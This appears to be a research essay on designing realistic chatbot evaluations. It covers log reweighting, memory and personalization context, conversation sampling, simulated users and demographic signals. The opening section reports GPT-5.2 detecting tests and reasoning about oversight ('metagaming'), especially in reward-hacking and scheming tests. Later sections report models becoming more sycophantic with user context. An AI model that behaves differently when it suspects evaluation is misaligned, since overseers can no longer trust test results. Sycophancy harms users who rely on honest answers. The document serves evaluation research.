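Another problem with artificial prompts is that a model may recognize them as a test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues measured it by asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations with the model as real use or an evaluation. They also used a monitor to look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

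| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on a task) | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
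| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.9% | 0.84% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the live conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognize a test without acting on it. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about oversight while solving AIME problems, although the detector identified nearly all of them. In the reward-hacking tests, it reasoned about oversight three times out of four, and a monitor rated the average influence of this reasoning on its decisions at 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.08 in live traffic. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning. To measure the effect on behavior directly, an evaluator would have to give the model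 the same task with and without the cues that reveal a test.

The similar figures for live and simulated traffic are reassuring, but a model might still be able to tell the two apart. The detector's task was to separate real use from evaluations, not to compare a real chat with its replay. Also, a prompt's artificial form reveals a test more than an unusual subject does. OpenAI notes that many of its evaluations consist of difficult prompts from real traffic and avoid this problem. An evaluator can therefore select only the hardest real conversations and keep the test realistic, but it will no longer measure a typical rate.

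### Reweighting a log

An evaluator with a realistic but lopsided log can correct its proportions by weighting, as in the earlier example of light and heavy users, but with kinds of prompt as the groups:

$$\hat\theta\;=\;\sum_g W_g\,\bar y_g$$

Here $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of live use and $\bar y_g$ is the share of the group's graded answers that show the behavior. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it, with ten difficulty levels as the groups, on a language model test in which some prompts had failed to produce usable rewrites.

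Consider a log with too many health questions.

| | Share of the log | Share of live use | Rate of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Other questions | 80% | 95% | 1% |

The raw rate is $0.20\times4\%+0.80\times1\%=1.6\%$. With the live shares, it becomes $0.05\times4\%+0.95\times1\%=1.15\%$. This gives each health question a quarter of its original weight and every other question about 1.19 times its original weight. The correction is the 15-point excess of health questions multiplied by the 3-point difference between the rates, or 0.45 points, so it would be zero if both groups had the same rate.

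### Where the weights come from

For ChatGPT, the most useful weights come from OpenAI. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, purpose, age group and country. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the files for anyone to reuse with attribution. According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month from adults on consumer plans and added random noise to protect privacy. The documentation also includes the classifier's prompts, so an evaluator can label a public log in the same way.

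That matching matters because studies can define similar labels differently. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and found that most were related to work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a worldwide figure of 27% from OpenAI's researchers. WildChat's unusual users probably explain much of that gap, but Ma and colleagues also counted academic and technical requests as work, while OpenAI's classifier checks for a connection to work or employment.

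OpenAI's seven published topics are too broad to provide the weight in the example, because they group health with tutoring and how-to advice under "practical guidance". The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* gives a usable figure, from a report by OpenAI. But the right figure depends on whose use the evaluator wants to describe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health made up 10.1% of the donated conversations in India and 17.3% in Brazil. They counted conversations instead of messages and used different categories, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Using Brazil's 17.3% as the weight in the example gives a rate of about 1.5%, close to the raw figure.

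Weights also go out of date. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's data, work-related messages steadily fell as a share of consumer use between July 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that creating and analyzing media grew to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

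Researchers disagree about how much of this change comes from individuals using the models differently over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users' habits barely changed over six months and that newcomers drove most of the trends. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella followed 449 ChatGPT users for a median of 20 months and found that the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or thoughts rose by 13.7 percentage points for the average person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried, but that count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. Either way, a log from 2023 needs weights based on more recent use.

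### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no prompts in the sample. OpenAI's sample contains no conversations with attached files, so an evaluator couldn't use it to estimate how often answers in those conversations go wrong, even knowing exactly how common such conversations are. Public logs have the same gap for long tasks that use tools. Williams and colleagues used a simple random sample of WildChat. Weighting it by topic might have reduced some of the errors, but probably not the worst ones.

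Weighting also assumes that the prompts in a group resemble the live prompts they represent. Microsoft's *Health Check* reports that people on phones ask Copilot about symptoms and managing conditions at twice the rate of people on desktop computers, and that conversations about emotional wellbeing are 75% more common on phones. If the health questions in a log came mostly from desktops, they could have the right total weight but still differ from live health questions. In the example, if live health questions had a rate of 8% instead of 4%, the true overall rate would be 1.35%, but the reweighted estimate would remain at 1.15%.

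Smaller groups, such as health questions on phones, reduce this error if the log records the device. But each group then has fewer prompts, and companies may not publish the weights needed for each combination, such as topic and device. Evaluators should try to include language in the grouping, because more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and weighting by topic alone treats a question in Urdu and a question in English as interchangeable.

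Differences related to people's willingness to share are the hardest to correct. Someone who is ashamed of a question may ask it in a Temporary Chat or never use a service that publishes conversations. The logged questions on that subject then come from people who were less worried about being seen, and giving those questions more weight does not make them more like the missing ones.

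## How should earlier conversation and stored memory enter the test?

A test can include the right questions in the right proportions but omit the text that a chat app also gives the model from earlier turns, saved memories, older chats and custom instructions. Evaluators could add the same text through the API if providers published how their products select and word it. Providers mostly don't, so researchers have studied the memories that products store and built imitations of the systems that use them.

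### From a chat to a personalized answer

ChatGPT can save a memory for later chats by writing a short note to a tool called "bio". The data that users can request under European privacy law includes these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analyzed the data of 80 regular users and found 2,050 notes. Only 65 of the users had any, about 32 each on average.

Only 4% of the memory entries followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without a request, although a keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways. They used GPT-4o to label the contents, and it labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as names, and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. But 54% of the 65 users had at least one of these sensitive entries.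 These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of entries described a mental state, usually something the user wanted.

A realistic test account might therefore hold a few dozen short notes, many of them about what the user wants, and some accounts should hold none. Newer users probably have fewer notes than these participants, who all had at least 100 conversations. The data doesn't show which notes affected which answers.

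In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) divided personalization into three stages and had people check each stage to find out where the process goes wrong.

1. **Extraction.** A model turns past conversations into facts about the user. Human annotators judged an additional 22% of these facts problematic when they came from real conversations instead of synthetic ones. The most common error was overgeneralizing, such as concluding from one translation request that the user is learning French.
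2. **Matching.** A model picks the facts that should affect the answer to a new question. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while models picked 40% to 60%.
3. **Use.** A model writes the answer. Even when it received only facts that annotators considered relevant, they rated 54.6% of its personalized answers no better than generic ones.

The annotators judged the answers on behalf of users they didn't know, who might have rated them differently. Still, the first two stages matter for test design, because an evaluator who gives the model a short, correct list of relevant facts skips both stages and will miss the errors they cause.

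### What a profile does to the answers

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISK, a test that sends the same question with a user profile, with retrieved memories, with both or with neither. The profile covers ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotions and preferences. The memories are invented conversations on related subjects, and none of the conversations contains the answer. When the system classifies a question as needing memory, it retrieves the three closest passages.

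The table averages the scores of the 13 models, on a scale where 100 is best.

| | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to this user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Because the design crosses the two kinds of context, it can also show whether their effects add up. In a statistical model of the sycophancy scores, which run from 1 to 5, the profile alone lowered the score by 2.08 points and memories alone lowered it by 0.56. Together they lowered it by 2.31, less than the sum of the separate effects. The content of the profile also mattered. When the researchers reversed the user's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

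But part of the decline is built into the test. A model that knows nothing about the user can't insert irrelevant personal details, so the first score is bound to be near 100. The sycophancy grader also measures how far an answer drifts from a general one toward the user's preferences. Wang, Wu and colleagues accept that some of this drift may be welcome, for example when a chatbot adapts its tone to someone who is upset.

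PRISK is also a stress test. Few real accounts are likely to contain all ten attributes, and the researchers wrote the memories to elicit failures. *PersistBench* (2026) goes further by pairing objective questions with memories that contain false or extreme views. Tests like these can show that memory can distort an answer, but not how often this happens with real users.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real histories instead. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent an average of 90 messages each to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and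 the change, in percentage points, when the model also received a student's chats or a memory profile summarizing them.

| Model | No context | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

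Jain and colleagues also tried synthetic chats of the same length that were unrelated to the student. These raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the real chats' effect on these two models may therefore come simply from having a long context. An evaluator who compared a full history only with an empty one would attribute the whole change to personalization. Unrelated chats of equal length are a better control, much as twin accounts were in the search audits.

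The memory profiles, unlike the raw chats, came with an instruction to personalize the answer. The researchers suggest that this instruction may have influenced the models more than the facts about the student did. Commercial products use their own instructions, so the 45-point increase does not apply to the Gemini app. The Llama figures are also less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' histories after the model responded to them with nonsense.

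### Real histories are messier

Synthetic histories avoid the privacy problems of real ones, and researchers can control what they contain. But Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that synthetic histories are too uniform and explicit. A synthetic user may announce that she is a vegetarian, while a real one may keep asking how to replace the meat in recipes. Real users also write fiction and play roles. If a middle-aged professional once pretended to be a student in a chat, the chatbot should not later put the student's details in his résumé.

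*AlpsBench* uses 2,500 real histories from WildChat, each 6 to 249 turns long. GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions. The researchers kept only users whose histories contained implicit information, so the mix of histories does not match WildChat's, let alone a commercial chatbot's.

Real users are not necessarily more varied than synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extracted facts differed between users. WildChat, a log of real conversations, scored 0.656, while three synthetic datasets scored between 0.649 and 0.706. Filtering the log and selecting users for diversity raised its score to 0.737. Such a sample is useful for finding unusual failures, but it overrepresents unusual people. Zhang and colleagues also identified users by internet address, which could count people who share a connection as one user.

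### Drawing answers, conversations or users

An evaluator with a log of real histories must decide what to draw from it. Suppose the log contains three users:

- User A has one conversation with 40 answers, and 8 of them show the behavior.
- User B has nine conversations with 4 answers each, and none shows it.
- User C has two conversations with 2 answers each, and one of the 4 answers shows it.

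The log then has 80 answers in 12 conversations.

| What the evaluator draws at random | Chance of drawing from A's long conversation | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 50% | 11.3% |
| A conversation, then one of its answers | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| A user, then a conversation, then an answer | 33.3% | 15% |

Sampling answers uniformly, as Deployment Simulation does, gives more weight to long conversations because they contain more answers. Sampling conversations uniformly weights them equally, whatever their length, but gives more weight to people who start many chats. Sampling users first removes both effects. An evaluator who has sampled conversations can still recover the per-answer rate by weighting each sampled answer by the number of answers in its conversation.

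Evaluators can also grade whole conversations. Two of the 12 contain the behavior, or 16.7%. Anthropic graded whole conversations in its study of personal guidance, which Willison (2026) quotes. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Like the ever-exposed rate for users, the share of conversations containing the behavior rises with the number of answers. If each answer independently had a 2% chance of being sycophantic, 10% of conversations with 5 answers would contain sycophancy, but 64% of those with 50 would. Some of the difference between topics could therefore arise because people talk longer about some of them.

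The chance per answer may also change as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, a model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely after many messages. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

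To check this, an evaluator needs enough answers from late in conversations, which a random sample of conversations rarely provides. The evaluator can sample early, middle and late answers separately, then weight each group by its share of real use. Context that matters only in rare situations needs to be sampled separately in the same way. OpenAI found that responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without its safety summaries, so a random sample of chats would reveal little about their effect.

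### Another model's answers in the history

A replay usually keeps the answers that an older model gave earlier in the conversation, whereas after release the new model will continue from its own answers. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), a paper on training models, formalizes the general point that each model, together with its environment, produces its own distribution of histories. The older model's answers can therefore distort a replay even if users ask both models the same questions.

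For example, suppose the new model gives a sycophantic second answer 20% of the time if the first was sycophantic and 2% of the time if it was not. The old model's first answers were sycophantic in 30% of conversations, but the new model's would be sycophantic in 5%. Replaying the old model's first answers gives a sycophancy rate of $0.30\times20\%+0.70\times2\%=7.4\%$ for the new model's second answer. With its own first answers, the new model's rate would be $0.05\times20\%+0.95\times2\%=2.9\%$.

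Anthropic used this effect deliberately to stress-test a new model, selecting real guidance conversations that people had shared through its feedback button. Metaphor & Illusion Dashboard's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a history of sycophantic answers makes it harder for Claude to change direction, because the model tends to stay consistent with that history. A model can also inherit earlier answers in real use, for instance when a user continues an old chat after an update or when a product switches models partway through. A replay represents those cases accurately, but they are only part of the traffic.

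*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The researchers replaced every earlier answer in conversations about tasks such as coding and math with "Acknowledged", then had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 50.9% of failures became successes and 14.7% of successes became failures. Scores rose for four of the models but fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2.

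Some of these results would have changed even without the edits. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits at a temperature of zero, 17 did not have the same kind of effect in all three runs. A replay therefore needs a control in which the same model continues from the unedited history. They ran this control for one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that replacing one earlier answer still raised the score by 0.085 on average.

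If the tested model writes all its own answers but the user's messages stay fixed, those messages may not fit the answers. The model may ask how long a pain has lasted, and the next scripted message may be "Thanks, I'll try that." After a few such turns, the evaluator is measuring how the model treats a user who ignores it. Li and colleagues note that their results don't capture how users would have adapted.

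Replaying only one answer avoids this problem, but can't show how a conversation would develop. A second model can instead write the user's side as the conversation unfolds. *SPINE* (2026) does this for up to 25 turns, with each challenge responding to the tested model's last reply. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) runs ten rounds of argument between two models and limits the challenger to 150 to 200 words, so that length doesn't make an argument seem more persuasive. Results from such tests depend on how realistically the second model imitates a person.

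### Letting context build up

Real people can supply both sides of the history if the study lasts long enough. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's previous sessions, updated each night. In the survey group, it received a description based on a pre-study questionnaire. In the control group, it received no information from earlier days.

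As the days passed, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, by about the same amount. Personal disclosures per session also rose, by about 0.16 a day in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, although this comparison was exploratory. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited memory with the whole increase.

After the first session, the memory group was less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, even though there was nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the personalization instructions, which only the memory and survey groups' chatbots had received. Giving the control chatbot the same instructions with an empty memory would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the memories.

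The study measured people's reactions more than the chatbot's behavior, but an evaluator could end a similar trial by sending every participant's chatbot the same test questions. The histories would contain the tested model's answers and the person's real responses. They would still be short, at no more than 100 minutes per person, and would cover topics the researchers chose. A field evaluation, such as the one Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran with 800 users, can draw on years of context that people built for their own purposes. But it can't assign that context at random, so it is better suited to measuring what users receive than to isolating the effect of memory.

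## How can a test represent different users?

An evaluator can test how a chatbot treats different people by using real accounts or creating simulated users, also called sock puppets. Real accounts contain context that nobody outside the company could reconstruct, but they are expensive to access and hard to control. Simulated users are cheap to create and easy to control, but they may not resemble any real user.

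### Questions asked from people's own accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users log in to their real accounts, open a new chat for each of 13 questions, and paste the answers into a survey. Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as movies, haircuts and credit cards. Two came from the MMLU benchmark and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgment. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models through the API.

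Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers to the question of which companies the user might like, but in 35% of the participants' answers. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The participants' answers varied more than the API answers on all nine recommendation questions, by all three measures of variety.

The sample does not support estimates for all users. Weights could correct for the equal quotas of Black and White men and women, but not easily for dropout. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some did not want to log in to a chatbot, and people wary of logging in may also keep different things in their accounts than people who are willing to.

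The benchmark questions aren't typical either. The researchers chose four whose answers already varied through the API, to avoid questions with obvious answers. The results show that answers to such questions can change, but not how often answers change across a whole benchmark.

### One answer per person

No participant asked the same question twice or asked it with memory off, so the results don't show whether the drop from 93% to 35% came from personalization or from the app's system prompt, the version of the model behind the app, or the day and place of the test. Apps and APIs give different answers even with memory off.

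| | All accounts behave alike | Accounts differ completely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an account's answer includes Tesla | 35% for everyone | 100% for 35% of users, 0% for the rest |
| Share of all answers that include Tesla | 35% | 35% |
| Answers to two different users disagree | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Two answers to the same user disagree | 45.5% | 0% |

In the first case, the app recommends Tesla less often than the API does, without any personalization. Only the last row distinguishes the two cases, and it requires a second answer from each person.

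Other results suggest that both causes contributed. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that Gemini recommended dating apps aimed at queer people in 39% of its API answers but to only 8 of 72 queer participants (11%). Personalization should have made such recommendations more common for these users, so something else about the Gemini app probably made them rarer. ChatGPT, by contrast, recommended no such apps through the API but recommended at least one to 14 of 77 queer participants. Some information about users clearly reached the models, too. Participants said that 59% of the non-chain restaurants ChatGPT suggested were local, as were 81% of Gemini's.

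The survey may also have changed what it measured, because it told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions. Since 68% had not known the memory feature existed, some accounts may have held more information during the study than usual.

A better design would have each participant ask a question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, in random order. Asking all 13 questions this way would take 52 chats, and in pilot tests people dropped out when the survey had more than 13 questions. Each participant could instead ask just three of the questions, which would take 12 chats. With 400 participants, about 92 people would ask each question.

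### What people want and what they get

In *Personalization Double Binds*, a revised version of *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared the field answers with what people want. They asked 1,200 people which of 60 tasks a chatbot should personalize. The share who wanted personalization ranged from 66% for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" to 21% for two questions about Python code. The field answers appear to come from the same 800 people and 13 questions as in the earlier version, so they do not independently confirm its results.

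The researchers measured personalization as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, both chatbots usually personalized more than people wanted. But this result can't establish that chatbots personalize too much, because random decoding alone would put the score above zero and the comparison is between a share of recommendations and a share of people.

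The measure is more convincing where answers hardly varied. Of 387 ChatGPT users who received a usable answer about what cuisine to cook, 378 got both Italian and Mexican among their five suggestions, four got Ethiopian and one got Vietnamese. Random variation could not have hidden strong personalization, so ChatGPT was evidently doing little of the personalization most people said they wanted.

Comparisons between groups are also more reliable, because random decoding affects men and women alike. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues measured how much the two groups' recommendations differed, then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Most of the 22 preregistered comparisons showed no significant difference. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods. With about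 200 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences.

### Three kinds of simulated user

Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried to reproduce the field answers by giving the API models three kinds of artificial context.

| Simulated user | What the model received before the question |
|---|---|
| Random history | A randomly chosen WildChat conversation |
| Relevant history | One of the 100 WildChat conversations most similar to the question |
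| Written profile | A one-sentence description of a person and five personal statements |

Both kinds of history produced less variety than the field answers, while the written profiles usually produced more. The profiles combined random entries from two datasets, so one might describe the same person as a mayor working on village infrastructure and a retiree with eight grandchildren.

The profiles probably produced too much variety because every simulated user had one. In the field study, 40% of the ChatGPT users had no saved memories, so a more realistic set of simulated users would include many with no profile. Matching the amount of variety would still not be enough, because simulated users could get recommendations as varied as those real accounts get, but for entirely different companies.

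The researchers also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users of each kind they tested. The same model's scores varied between these users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. This is cleaner evidence that context matters than the Tesla comparison, because the model and the way of accessing it stayed the same, and repeated runs without context varied less. But nobody has run the 514 questions through real accounts, so the actual variation between users could be smaller or larger.

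Researchers often use written profiles, or personas, without checking whom the personas represent. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies published at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 35% discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative, and 43% aimed at an unspecified "general population". Sixty percent put the model in a situation that real users would be unlikely to create, for example by telling it to suppose that a person is politically liberal. The reviewers searched for the word "persona", so they missed studies that use other terms.

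### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 contributors to the PRISM dataset, who each chatted with four models and ranked the models. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using a profile of the person's demographics, values and wishes for AI.

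As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users. The scores behind the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, although a high correlation is easier to reach with so few models. Predictions for individuals were poor. A simulated user picked the same favorite as the real person 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings of the models predicted their favorite 68.8% of the time.

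The simulated users also behaved differently. Another model rated their messages on several scales from 1 to 10.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the messages | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Flattery of the chatbot and eager agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Unprompted personal disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Ranked the first model in the list best | 24.1% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model in the list best | 28.6% | 7.2% |

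People brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while the simulated users tended to raise standard debates about remote work or universal basic income. An evaluator who used these simulated users to study political bias would see few of the questions most likely to reveal it.

These differences changed how the tested models behaved. On the same kind of scale, the models' answers were 0.41 points more sycophantic and 1.25 points more opinionated with simulated users than with people. A sycophantic message from the user tended to make the model's next answer more sycophantic in real conversations but less sycophantic in simulated ones. A test that uses simulated users to measure how sycophancy changes over a long chat could therefore get the direction of the change wrong. Kirk and colleagues used a simple simulation method and point to newer ones that may do better.

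Simulated users have similar problems in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a booking. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how often agents succeed. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded with American participants on 30.8% of the tasks where they had never succeeded with simulated users, but on only 39% of the tasks where their simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this may be chance, since tasks chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average on a second test. But if the pattern is real, subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated result would not correct it.

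Simulated users can therefore be good enough for comparing models that clearly differ. They are also useful for finding failures, if a real person could plausibly have written the same messages. They are not enough on their own to estimate how often real users encounter a behavior, or how much users differ. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) takes two useful precautions. It scores how faithfully the simulator plays its persona separately from how well the assistant performs, and it runs each task with a neutral user with no persona, for comparison.

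### Bots with real histories

Auditors of recommender systems also had to choose between real and invented users. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues criticize earlier audits for using bots that watched far more extreme content than any real person does. They also point out that auditors can learn little about the recommender from a bot that follows recommendations to partisan videos unless they know what the same user would have watched without the recommender.

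One study used bots to copy real people's YouTube viewing. The researchers drew sequences of 120 videos from a panel of 87,988 Americans who shared their browsing. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of one person's sequence, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar. Comparing the first bot with the others showed how the person's choices differed from what the recommender alone would have supplied.

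On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the real person, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The researchers were able to study this rare group because they deliberately included many such viewers. Histories with a substantial far-right component made up 1.12% of the total but 93 of the 125 in this experiment.

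A chatbot evaluator could use the same method by copying one consenting person's context into several test accounts, then continuing each differently. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots switch from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. A similar test could show how many new conversations it takes for an old memory to stop influencing a chatbot's answers. The method suits YouTube better in one respect, because a bot can play the next recorded video whatever the site recommends, while a recorded chat message may not fit the chatbot's new answer.

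### Signaling who the user is

Researchers usually test whether a chatbot treats two groups differently by sending the same request twice and changing only a signal of the user's identity. In OpenAI's large-scale study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated answers for users with different first names. They then had GPT-4o judge whether the difference between two answers matched a harmful stereotype, without showing it which user received which answer.

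Random decoding can produce such a difference by accident. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way around. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate:

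$$H(A,B)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_F(x)-h_R(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $h_F$ is the chance that a pair of answers fits the stereotype about groups $A$ and $B$, and $h_R$ is the chance that it fits the stereotype with the groups swapped. If names have no effect, $H$ is zero.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1% on random English prompts. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The results for gender are more reliable than those for race, because GPT-4o's judgments correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, so names could not have affected the rest, but other signals of identity could have.

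The choice of signal matters a great deal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled race in four ways and asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed that a user with a given signal was Black.

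| Signal | Example | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | A memory note that the user is a Black man | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory note that the user is called Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | The request rewritten in African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A real chat by a Black participant in another study | Under 2% | Under 2% |

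The researchers recorded how each signal changed the answer to every prompt. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when race was signaled in the same way, but the changes for a single group had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the signals were different. The way the researchers signaled race therefore affected the answers more than which race they signaled.

The direction of the measured bias also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal showed a bias in favor of Black users and another showed a bias in favor of White users, and the difference was too large to be chance. A study that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time. The majority could still be wrong, because researchers chose the four signals rather than sampling them from the ways people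 reveal their race.

Each signal also changes something besides the user's apparent group. A name suggests social class as well as race, and rewriting a request in another dialect changes its grammar and reading level. OLMo 2, the third model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect still changed its answers. How the model receives the information can matter too. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful stereotypes about twice as often when a name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions.

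Stating a fact about the user isolates that attribute best, but it can greatly exaggerate what users experience. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for movies. GPT-4o mini then recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and to 6% of the White ones. In the field study, it recommended the film to one of 400 ChatGPT users, about half of whom were Black. The error can also depend on the behavior being tested. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused fewer requests written in a dialect than requests with a stated identity. A test that used only stated identities would therefore have overestimated refusals for people who write in that dialect without stating their identity.

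Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each. To estimate the difference that users encounter, an evaluator also has to know how often people send each signal. If most users never mention their race, even a large effect of stating it should have little weight in the average.

### Effects that depend on other attributes

Eloundou and colleagues found the most harmful gender stereotypes with White-sounding names and the fewest with Asian-sounding names. A single figure for the effect of gender therefore depends on how many users of each race the test includes. The same is true of any attribute whose effect varies with another attribute.

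Suppose a chatbot makes factual errors at the following rates.

| | User has a degree | User has no degree |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 10% | 12% |
| Learning English | 12% | 24% |

Being a learner adds 2 points to the error rate for people with a degree and 12 points for people without one. A test with equal numbers in all four cells would report an average effect of 7 points. But if 80% of the target population have degrees, the average effect is $0.8\times2+0.2\times12=4$ points. If only 30% do, it is 9 points. In general, the average effect of attribute $A$ is

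$$\sum_b P(b)\,\big[\mu(1,b)-\mu(0,b)\big],$$

where $b$ is a value of the other attribute, $P(b)$ is its share of the target population, and $\mu(a,b)$ is the rate of the behavior in each cell.

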